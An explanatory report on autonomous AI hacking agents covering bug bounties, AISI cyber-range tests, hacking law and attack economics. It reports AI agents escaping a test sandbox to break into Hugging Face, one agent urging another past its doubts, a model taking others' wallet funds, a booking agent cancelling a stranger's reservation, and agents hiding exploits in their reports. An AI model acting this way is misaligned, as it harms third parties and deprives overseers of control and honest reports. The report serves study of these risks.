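# Autonomous AI agents in hacking: bug bounties, crime and who gets the capability

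## How break-ins work, who pays for them, and what AI agents now do

AI systems can now find flaws in software and break into computer networks with little or no human help. Some of this work is legal. Companies hire people to attack their own systems, and many reward outsiders who report flaws. Criminals do much the same technical work without permission and make their money from theft and extortion. The companies that build the strongest AI models restrict what strangers can do with them, so access to a capable system also depends on who the user is. All of this bears on whether hacking is the first trade in which an AI agent running on its own earns more than it costs.

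### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. Examples include a login page that accepts a wrong password under odd conditions and a company folder that an administrator left open to the internet by mistake. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and some flaws are useless to an attacker. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so named because they have had zero days to prepare. Once the software's maker publishes a fix (a "patch"), the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it stays dangerous on every machine without the patch.

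Breaking into a company usually takes more than one flaw. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder gathers information about the target, gets into a first machine or account, and secures that access so it isn't lost. The intruder then collects passwords and other credentials, gains administrator rights, and moves from machine to machine. The last stage is achieving the objective, typically control of the system that manages every account in the organisation. In practice the stages overlap, and an intruder who gets stuck goes back and tries another way.

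### Who pays

The steadiest money is in salaries and contracts. Large organisations employ security staff and also hire outside firms for penetration testing, in which the firm attacks the client's systems for an agreed period and reports what it finds. SpecterOps (2026), an American penetration testing firm, announced in November 2026 that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models in authorised tests for corporate customers.

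A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities under published rules. The rules set the scope, which is the systems that outsiders may test and the actions they may take. In triage, staff check whether a reported flaw is real, whether someone else has already reported it, and how serious it is. The organisation pays only if the report passes these checks, so hunters get nothing for the time and money they spend on failed searches.

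Some people sell exploits instead of reporting the flaws behind them. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts the price of an exploit for a browser zero-day at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. It also cites earlier RAND research that found zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Buyers pay for secrecy as well as code, because an exploit loses most of its value when someone else finds and reports the same flaw. Cheap automated searching makes that more likely.

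The remaining route is criminal exploitation, which means using a vulnerability without permission for gain, for example by stealing money or data, extorting the victim, or selling access to other criminals.

These routes differ in how much of an intrusion has to succeed before someone gets paid. A bounty hunter can often stop after finding one flaw and showing that it is real. An exploit seller needs code that works reliably on someone else's target. An extortionist has to complete nearly every step of the intrusion, avoid being removed long enough to do damage, and then collect from someone who doesn't want to pay. A salaried tester gets paid even in a week when they find nothing.

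### From a model to a cyber agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes useful for hacking when someone connects it to an agent framework, the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. The model receives a goal and a list of available tools, then writes a command. The framework runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next one. This loop can continue for many hours, until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. A cyber agent is an AI model connected to tools in this way to do security work over many steps.

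Most of the tools are old. According to RUSI's commentary, Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite, which automate parts of finding and exploiting flaws, became widely available in the 2000s, and both attackers and defenders adopted them. People still needed skill to decide what to run next and interpret the results, but models now make many of those decisions.

The framework also affects test results. Booz Allen argues that evaluating a model in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cyber services, so its claim calls for some caution, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has reached a similar view of its own measurements. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI wrote that its simple framework and its cap on tokens both hold success rates down. Tokens are the word fragments that a model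 reads and writes, and developers usually charge by them. More tokens allow more attempts, so a bigger budget buys some additional successes.

It also matters where the model runs. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, monitor accounts and cut people off. These measures, along with training the model to refuse, are its safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run the model outside the developer's control. Nobody can recall a copy or see what its user does with it. Some users have legitimate reasons to want this. For example, a defence ministry looking for flaws in secret code may not want to send the code to a foreign company. RUSI recommends locally run models for this sort of work, but expects closed ones to stay ahead on some tasks.

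The idea of machines hacking by themselves is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems, without human help, attacked and defended programs written for the contest. By 2025, such systems were working on real software. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes several examples from that summer. An agent from the company XBOW topped the US leaderboard of the bounty platform HackerOne. Seven teams in a new DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, and Google reported that its Big Sleep system had found dozens in open-source projects. In August Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had disrupted a criminal who used Claude to break into networks, choose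 which data to steal and set the sums to demand.

### Three degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers quite different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Under step-by-step approval, the agent proposes each action and a human decides whether to allow it. Van Tuyl (2026), in *Sage*, describes such an assistant, which SpecterOps offers to professional testers. It plans tasks inside a network where the testers already have a foothold, and waits for their approval. This saves labour, but the tester has to stay present to approve each step.

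A supervised agent runs most of the operation, while a human makes a few decisions, such as which target to attack or whether to go further once inside. Booz Allen considers this possible today for much of an intrusion. Its main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, which Booz Allen describes as almost entirely the work of AI. One person can oversee several such operations at once, so the labour cost per target falls sharply.

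An unattended agent does the whole job, from choosing a target to collecting payment, with no human involved. This is much harder than breaking in without help, because choosing a target and getting paid are only partly technical. A legal bounty hunter has to read the programme's rules, write a convincing report, answer questions about it and hold an account that can receive money. A criminal needs a victim who can pay, a way to negotiate, and a way to take the money without getting caught. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was an autonomous intrusion into a real network, but not an example of an agent running the whole job through to payment.

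Most published tests measure the middle of the job. A person names the target, the agent works alone, and a person scores the result.

### The institute's first test networks

AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a small system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

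Puzzles test skills one at a time, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. An agent that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power), so noticing and recovering from failures matters as much as skill at any one step. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

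By May a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. AISI also uses shorter tasks to track progress. It looks at the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, and measures their length by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The models of that spring beat both trends, though AISI had few tasks long enough to measure them properly.

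### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, and on 1 December 2026 it published the results of one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no planted way in. The accompanying paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a path through a network that experts designed to resist attack.

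Three OpenAI models tried it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on the market only since July, and AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The two Astra models cost about the same per hour, roughly ten or eleven dollars, so the newer one is cheaper almost entirely because it is faster. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but building a test and passing it are different tasks.

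Succeeding in all twelve runs is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the model almost always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. The $168 covers only the use of the model on one prepared target, not the cost of the people who set up the test or of any search for a target worth attacking.

How the models got in may matter more than the price. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk framework. A model qualifies for that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits across many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention,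 or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second condition.

### From a simulated network to a real one

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the service that OpenAI sells to the public. The network had automated security controls but no team of defenders watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about the later stages of an intrusion than about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

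Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has less to navigate, but also fewer ways in, since there are no employees to deceive. Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair as a description of the models' technical skill, but it is less clear whether it applies to their chances against an actively defended network.

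The other evidence on that point is thin and somewhat discouraging for the attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an attacking agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 against an AI defender in the same simulated network, and in some set-ups the defender stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. However, Opus 4.6 is a far weaker attacker than GPT-6.2 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve evading detection, the skill a watched network would test hardest, the score barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

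Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened. Both findings could be right, because "hardened" has no standard measure and AISI's models had a head start. Irregular still judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets.

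Some direct evidence also comes from real systems. RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing on a large organisation's live network. AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. AISI was cooperating with the attack, as any company does when it pays for a test.

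## What separates permitted hacking from crime

Permitted hacking differs from crime in whether the owner consented and what the person knew and intended. Suppose a tester gets past a company's login page, reads one customer record to prove that the method works, and writes up the steps. The company may pay for the report if it invited the testing, but without that invitation the same actions may be a crime, even if the tester never uses what they saw.

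Professional hackers usually know whether they have permission, but an AI agent may have no information beyond its user's typed instructions. In several cases from 2026, agents went well beyond those instructions.

### The conditions of legitimate bounty work

Bounty programmes differ in their details, but legitimate work under any of them meets five conditions.

The owner of a system has to agree to testing before it starts. A bug bounty programme gives this permission publicly, so a hunter who follows its rules needs no individual contract. The permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. A shop can invite hackers to attack its own website, but not the systems of the bank that processes its payments. In 2019, police arrested two testers inside an Iowa courthouse in a case where that authority was disputed. The state's court administration had hired their firm, Coalfire,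 to test the building's security, but county officials disputed the state's right to allow a break-in there. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The rules for permitted hacking often forbid some methods, such as flooding a server with traffic or tricking employees. Hackers can also easily go out of scope by accident, because a flaw in a permitted system often gives direct access to another system that the rules don't mention.

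To stay within what is permitted, a hacker must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw. Reading one record from a test account is usually enough to show that a database is exposed. Copying the whole database adds little evidence and causes harm. Bug bounty programmes make this limit somewhat less clear by paying more for severe flaws, which gives hunters a reason to show how far they could have gone. An agent told to achieve the greatest possible impact, but not told when to stop, is likely to exceed the limit.

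**Reporting to the owner.** The hunter reports the flaw privately, as bounty rules generally require, and gives the owner time to fix it. Researchers have long argued about this approach. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes one camp that favours publishing flaws at once to force owners to act, and another that favours private notice and an agreed timetable. Someone who writes an exploit for one product can warn its maker and hold the code back until a patch exists. Agents complicate the debate because, as the paper points out, the developer of a general hacking agent has no particular maker to warn.

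The owner of a system decides what to offer for a reported flaw. A bounty hunter may argue that the flaw deserves more, but threatening to publish customers' data unless the company pays is extortion, whatever the hunter calls it and even if they found the flaw lawfully.

### Other ways of dealing in flaws

Several other activities involve the same technical skill and meet only some of these conditions.

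| Activity | Owner's permission | Who learns of the flaw | Who sets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Open to anyone, within published rules | The owner | The owner |
| Penetration test | A contract with a chosen firm | The client | Both sides, in advance |
| Uninvited good-faith research | None | The owner, and often the public after a fix | Nobody, though some owners give a reward |
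| Sale to a broker or government | None from the people whose systems the buyer attacks | The buyer, who keeps it secret | Buyer and seller |
| Extortion presented as a bounty | None | The owner, under threat | The intruder |

A penetration testing contract can permit much more than a bounty programme does, including deceiving staff or moving from machine to machine for weeks. The client knows who the testers are and can phone them if something breaks.

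Most of the legal danger in uninvited research comes from testing live websites, because this means sending commands to someone else's machine. A researcher who takes apart a program on their own computer hasn't entered anyone else's system, so laws on computer access barely apply, although copyright law and licence terms might.

Selling an exploit isn't automatically a crime either, even though the buyer may want to use it against people who haven't consented. Governments that buy exploits rely on their own legal powers to use them this way. Sellers do face export controls. Happe and colleagues recount how a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on intrusion software. Researchers and bounty platforms objected that this would obstruct ordinary cross-border work, and the member states later narrowed the controls. A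 seller can also commit a crime in obtaining an exploit. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets for stealing exploits from the company and selling them to a Russian broker.

The best-known case of extortion presented as a bounty is Uber's. In November 2016 two hackers told the company they had copied its data and demanded a six-figure sum. They had used stolen passwords to get into its private code, found a key there, and used it to take records on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers also signed a confidentiality agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data.

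At the time, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was answering questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about an earlier breach. He didn't tell the agency about the new one. Uber's new management disclosed it a year later. Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the agency and of concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting, among other arguments, the claim that the confidentiality agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact.

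The hackers reported the flaw to the system's owner, but they had no permission, took far more than they needed to prove it, and demanded the money. Sullivan's crimes were acts of concealment, so the case doesn't make it illegal to pay a hacker, but it shows that an owner can't turn an intrusion into bounty work by paying for it afterwards.

### The law on access

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Congress never defined "without authorization", and courts have disagreed about what the Act covers.

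In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It read this part of the Act as covering people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to open. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close it, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

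The ruling makes it less likely that a researcher commits a federal crime just by breaking a website's terms of use. It doesn't help someone who gets past a login. It also leaves some doubt about systems whose owners meant to put up a barrier but forgot, which hackers and agents look for.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make such systems and their users safer. It excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owners. The policy didn't change the statute, so the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue researchers under the Act.

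Many bounty programmes reduce these risks with a safe harbour clause, in which the company declares that it treats research within its rules as authorised and promises not to sue over it. The clause offers real protection because a system's owner can authorise access to it. However, it can't authorise access to a third party's server that the hunter touches along the way, and it usually stops protecting a hunter who breaks the rules.

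Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter as written. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. A good motive is no defence. British security companies have campaigned for years for a defence that would cover responsible research, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya still started from section 1 in July 2026 when it analysed the most serious agent case so far in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

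Portugal has gone further and exempted some uninvited research from its cybercrime law, under a decree of December 2025 that has been in force since April 2026. In effect, the decree drops the need for prior permission but tightens the other conditions. Researchers may act only to find flaws and improve security, and may seek no financial gain beyond normal professional pay. They must do only what is needed to detect the flaw, and must report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Within ten days of the fix, they must delete any data they obtained. The decree also prohibits methods such as phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service.

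These rules all depend on what a person intended or knew. They are workable when someone tells an agent to rob a company, because the agent is then a tool and the person clearly intended the crime. They are harder to apply when nobody asked for the intrusion, or when the intruder meant well.

### Two flawed contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules, without anyone approving each payment. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran an experiment for Anthropic in which AI agents looked for flaws in recently deployed contracts and found two contracts that anyone could have robbed. The agents worked only on simulated copies of public code and did not enter anyone's system or take anyone's money, so the search itself needed no permission.

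Real money was at risk, so the researchers wrote to the developers of one contract, using contact details left in its code, but got no answer. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group that handles cryptocurrency emergencies, an anonymous hacker unconnected to the experiment withdrew all of the funds at risk and returned them to their owners. The researchers found nobody to contact about the other contract. Four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000.

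Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone gave the rescuer permission. The rescuer intended to take the money and then give it back. Under the British test, that purpose wouldn't matter if the rescuer knew the access was unauthorised. An American prosecutor might accept the rescue as good-faith correction of a flaw, but the 2022 policy wasn't written with the removal of other people's savings in mind. If something had gone wrong during the rescue, the rescuer would have been the obvious person to sue.

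Still, what happened to the other contract is a fair argument for acting, because waiting for permission from an owner nobody can find leaves the money for the next thief. SEAL has tried to address this with an agreement that lets outsiders move funds to an agreed address during an attack. This restores prior permission, but only if the contract's owners adopted the agreement beforehand.

An agent with a general instruction to protect people's funds would face the same problem. On the blockchain, a rescue and a theft look alike until the rescuer returns the money. A thief could also describe the job to the agent as a rescue.

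### A place in a fitness class

In August 2026 Australian media reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude. It soon told him it had found a way to book much further ahead than the system was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it could move him to the top. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, who was now off the list.

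The gym had given Andrew permission to manage his own bookings, but not to cancel a stranger's, whether he did it himself or through software. The missing check doesn't change that, but it may matter to a criminal charge. One Australian federal offence covers unauthorised access to "restricted" data, or changes to it, and data is restricted only if an access control system protects it. A defence lawyer could dispute whether a system that let any user cancel any booking met that definition.

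Intent is the larger obstacle. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the action and that the agent couldn't reverse it. Andrew wanted a better place on the list, which isn't the same as wanting to break into a booking system. But he asked his question after the agent had told him about getting around one limit, which made another workaround easier to foresee. If he had asked for the same workaround again, he would have struggled to claim ignorance.

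The blame could lie with Andrew, the developers of OpenClaw, Anthropic as the maker of the model, or whoever left the check out of the booking software. Happe and colleagues suggest comparing the user to a person who appoints someone to act for them, so that users stay responsible for what they could have foreseen when they delegated the task. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's much broader view that everyone who causally contributed to a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.

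Under the broader view, somebody always answers for the harm, but a thought experiment from the same paper shows its weakness. A developer builds a testing agent with good safeguards that keep it within scope. Later someone swaps in a stronger model, which gets past those safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted when the developer built them. The developer contributed to the harm, but it seems wrong to blame them for failing to prevent it. Foreseeability looks like the better guide, although it leaves some victims with nobody to pursue.

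### A borrowed wallet

A case from June 2026 did much less harm but involved reasoning that was, in one respect, more troubling. OpenAI gave a research model a task on Sepolia, a network where developers test cryptocurrency software with tokens that aren't meant to be worth anything. The model had no tokens to pay transaction fees, though it could have obtained some legitimately. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the model instead worked out which wallets developers had protected with commonly used recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens, and used it to pay the fees.

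No real money seems to have moved, so the theft was smaller than the headline suggests. But the task OpenAI gave the model did not include permission to use someone else's account, and the account's owner had agreed to nothing. In its reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical, then set the question aside on the ground that funds in such wallets were "effectively abandoned".

That argument treats weak security as consent, and it would apply equally to a wallet that held someone's savings. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended for anything to be taken, and the loss was probably too small for anyone to sue over. If real money had been taken, the owner would have a clear grievance against the company that ran the model, and prosecutors would have the same problem with intent as in the gym case.

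### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could write exploits, and had reduced their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, and had used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its production systems and copied solutions from a database.

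Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agents had pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board, but none of the activity improved their scores.

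OpenAI had permitted attacks on the test's own targets. It hadn't permitted attacks on Hugging Face, and had no authority to do so. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on towards the solution. Another paused because its assignment didn't cover an outside company, and a fellow agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

A prosecutor who found notes like these on a human suspect's laptop would have good evidence that the suspect acted knowingly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, similarly writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the act would have been a serious crime if a human had committed it. But a model can't stand trial, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to enter Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on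 AI risk, existing law requires a human defendant who knowingly or intentionally accesses a system without authorisation. This is a commentator's summary, but the lawyers' reading is similar.

Mishcon de Reya thinks the American Act would probably prohibit the conduct if a person had done it, but says it is unclear how the Act applies when no individual directed the intrusion. The firm doubts that anyone had the intent required by section 1 of the British Act, and sees a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do this kind of damage. Another section of the British Act does cover reckless acts that impair a computer, but only if the defendant knows the act is unauthorised.

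A court considering negligence would ask what OpenAI could have foreseen. By the company's own account, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't realize what this meant, and the evaluations resumed. Mishcon de Reya expects that the next company in this position will find it harder to claim it was surprised.

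Civil claims don't generally require criminal intent, so they may be the more realistic route to liability. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case, such as carelessness and a resulting loss. It helps the claimant here that OpenAI made the models, designed the test environment and ran the tests. In the gym case, different people had those roles, and each could blame another.

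### Agents that don't mention what they did

The owner of a system can't fix a flaw or undo the damage without knowing about it. The gym agent at least told its user what it had done. A study by ACTAVA, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Recursive Superintelligence suggests that such disclosure is unusual.

Researchers gave seven agents 157 office tasks in 35 open-source business applications, including medical records and finance software. The agents couldn't complete the tasks without exceeding their permissions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Exploited Software Vulnerabilities in Up to 64% of Tested Instances*, every agent sometimes exploited a flaw to finish anyway. The rates ranged from 20% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 64% for a version of OpenAI's Codex agent. The researchers identified exploits with a formal checker, which compared each agent's behaviour with mathematical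 rules, rather than relying on another model's judgement.

Agents exploited a flaw in 392 runs but acknowledged it in only six final answers. Much of this may be due to ignorance rather than concealment, because the agents seemed to recognise that they had exploited a flaw in just 98 cases. Even then, only one final answer mentioned it. Prompts to continue with unfinished work raised exploitation by an average of 44%.

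These tasks were designed so that an honest agent had to fail, so the rates are little evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary office work. The agents' silence about their intrusions is more worrying than the rates. A user who reads "task completed" has no reason to look for an intrusion, and won't report one to the system's owner. Such users could also benefit from unauthorised access many times without ever having the knowledge that criminal liability typically depends on.

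### Why the request doesn't settle it

A user might ask an AI model to check whether a server has a particular flaw and show that it can read a protected file. A hired tester and a thief could make the same request and get the same exploit. The model could ask for proof of permission, but a thief can paste in a bounty programme's rules, claim to own the server or invent a contract. Even a truthful user may be wrong about who owns part of a system, as the courthouse testers' client arguably was.

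When a human must approve each step an agent takes, an honest tester may notice that the agent is about to leave the scope and stop it, but a criminal will approve the step. Happe and colleagues therefore class human approval as protection against accidents, not against deliberate misuse.

Refusing every suspicious request also hinders defenders, because they handle the same material as attackers. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders analyse the intrusion, for example. But Mishcon de Reya warns that a malicious actor can pose as someone trying to keep systems secure. To tell defenders from attackers, a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, proof that the user controls the target, or confirmation from the target's owner.

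## When an autonomous attempt pays for itself

A tester and a thief pay about the same to run an agent on the same job, but they earn different amounts from a working exploit. For both, profit is the income from successful attempts minus the cost of every attempt, including the failures. Leaving out the failures makes almost any hacking agent look profitable, because one attempt often costs a few dollars and one success can bring in thousands.

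### The value of an attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal who only wants money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

A criminal pays to find a flaw only once, however many people the exploit affects, so popular software has been the better target. Suppose a criminal makes $1 per victim. A flaw in a program with 10 million users could bring in $10 million, enough to pay experts for years. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users could bring in only $10,000, and it is probably easier to find, but not a thousand times easier. If finding it takes $20,000 of expert time, the criminal loses $10,000, but if an agent can find it for $500, the criminal makes $9,500. Carlini and colleagues therefore predict more attacks on little-used software,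 whose owners have had some protection because attacking it wasn't profitable.

They also predict that language models will raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware encrypts everyone's files and demands payment, because criminals don't have time to read each victim's messages and work out what that person would pay most to protect. A language model can do this. The researchers tested the idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. Models also found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what they flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimate that the extra spending was worthwhile if a password was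 worth more than 40 cents.

The experiment assumes that the criminal has already broken in, and nobody tried to collect any money, so it shows what reading the files costs, but not what the rest of the extortion would cost. The prediction about little-used software seems better supported, because it depends mainly on searching getting cheaper.

### The break-even value

The formula above describes an exploit that works. Someone deciding whether to run an agent doesn't know whether it will, so the sum also needs a chance of success. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and pays V when it succeeds, then

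expected profit per attempt = p × V − c

The break-even value of V is c ÷ p. A $1 attempt that works once in a thousand tries needs a payout of at least $1,000 to break even. V is the whole income from a success, so for an exploit that affects many people it equals the profit per victim times the number of victims.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) includes an early version of this calculation. Runs with OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, which comes to $8.80 per successful exploit. A human expert would cost $25 by the paper's estimate, for half an hour's work at $50 an hour. But "one-day" vulnerabilities are already public, so the agent didn't have to search for them. An agent that has to find its own flaws succeeds far less often, and most of its budget goes on targets where it finds nothing.

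### Searching 2,849 contracts

For most software, V is hard to estimate. The value of a flaw in a hospital's booking system depends on what the intruder does with it, how many people use the system, and how fast someone fixes the flaw. The benchmark BountyBench uses bounty payments as a stand-in, but a bounty is only the amount the owner chose to offer.

Smart contracts avoid much of this problem. They hold money directly, their transactions are public, and a flaw can let someone withdraw the money without further steps. Researchers can copy the state of a blockchain at a chosen moment, run an exploit on the copy, and count how much money it takes. Xiao and colleagues used this method to build a benchmark called SCONE-bench. They then used it to search for new flaws and found the two unprotected contracts whose owners they couldn't reach.

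The search started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain between April and October 2025. Of these, 23,500 implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, and had published source code. Requiring at least $1,000 available for trading cut the list to 2,849. This filtering was important to the result because running the agent on all 23,500 would have cost about $28,700 at the same price per run, and the extra contracts had little money to take.

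OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each of the 2,849 contracts once, at an average cost of $1.22 and a total cost of $3,476. It found two exploitable flaws, a success rate of 0.07%, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. To break even, the exploits had to bring in an average of $1,738 each. They averaged $1,847, a gain of $109 each, or $218 in total.

That is a profit of about 6%, and it depends on two successes. One flaw was worth about $2,500, so if the agent had found only that one, the search would have lost nearly $1,000. Two successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one success in 400 contracts to one in 12,000, which puts the break-even value per flaw anywhere from roughly $500 to $14,000. The study shows that such a search can cover its model costs, but it is weak evidence that the next one would.

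Revenue depended more on timing than on the model's price. The flaw worth $2,500 in October could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against the token.

### The $4.6 million

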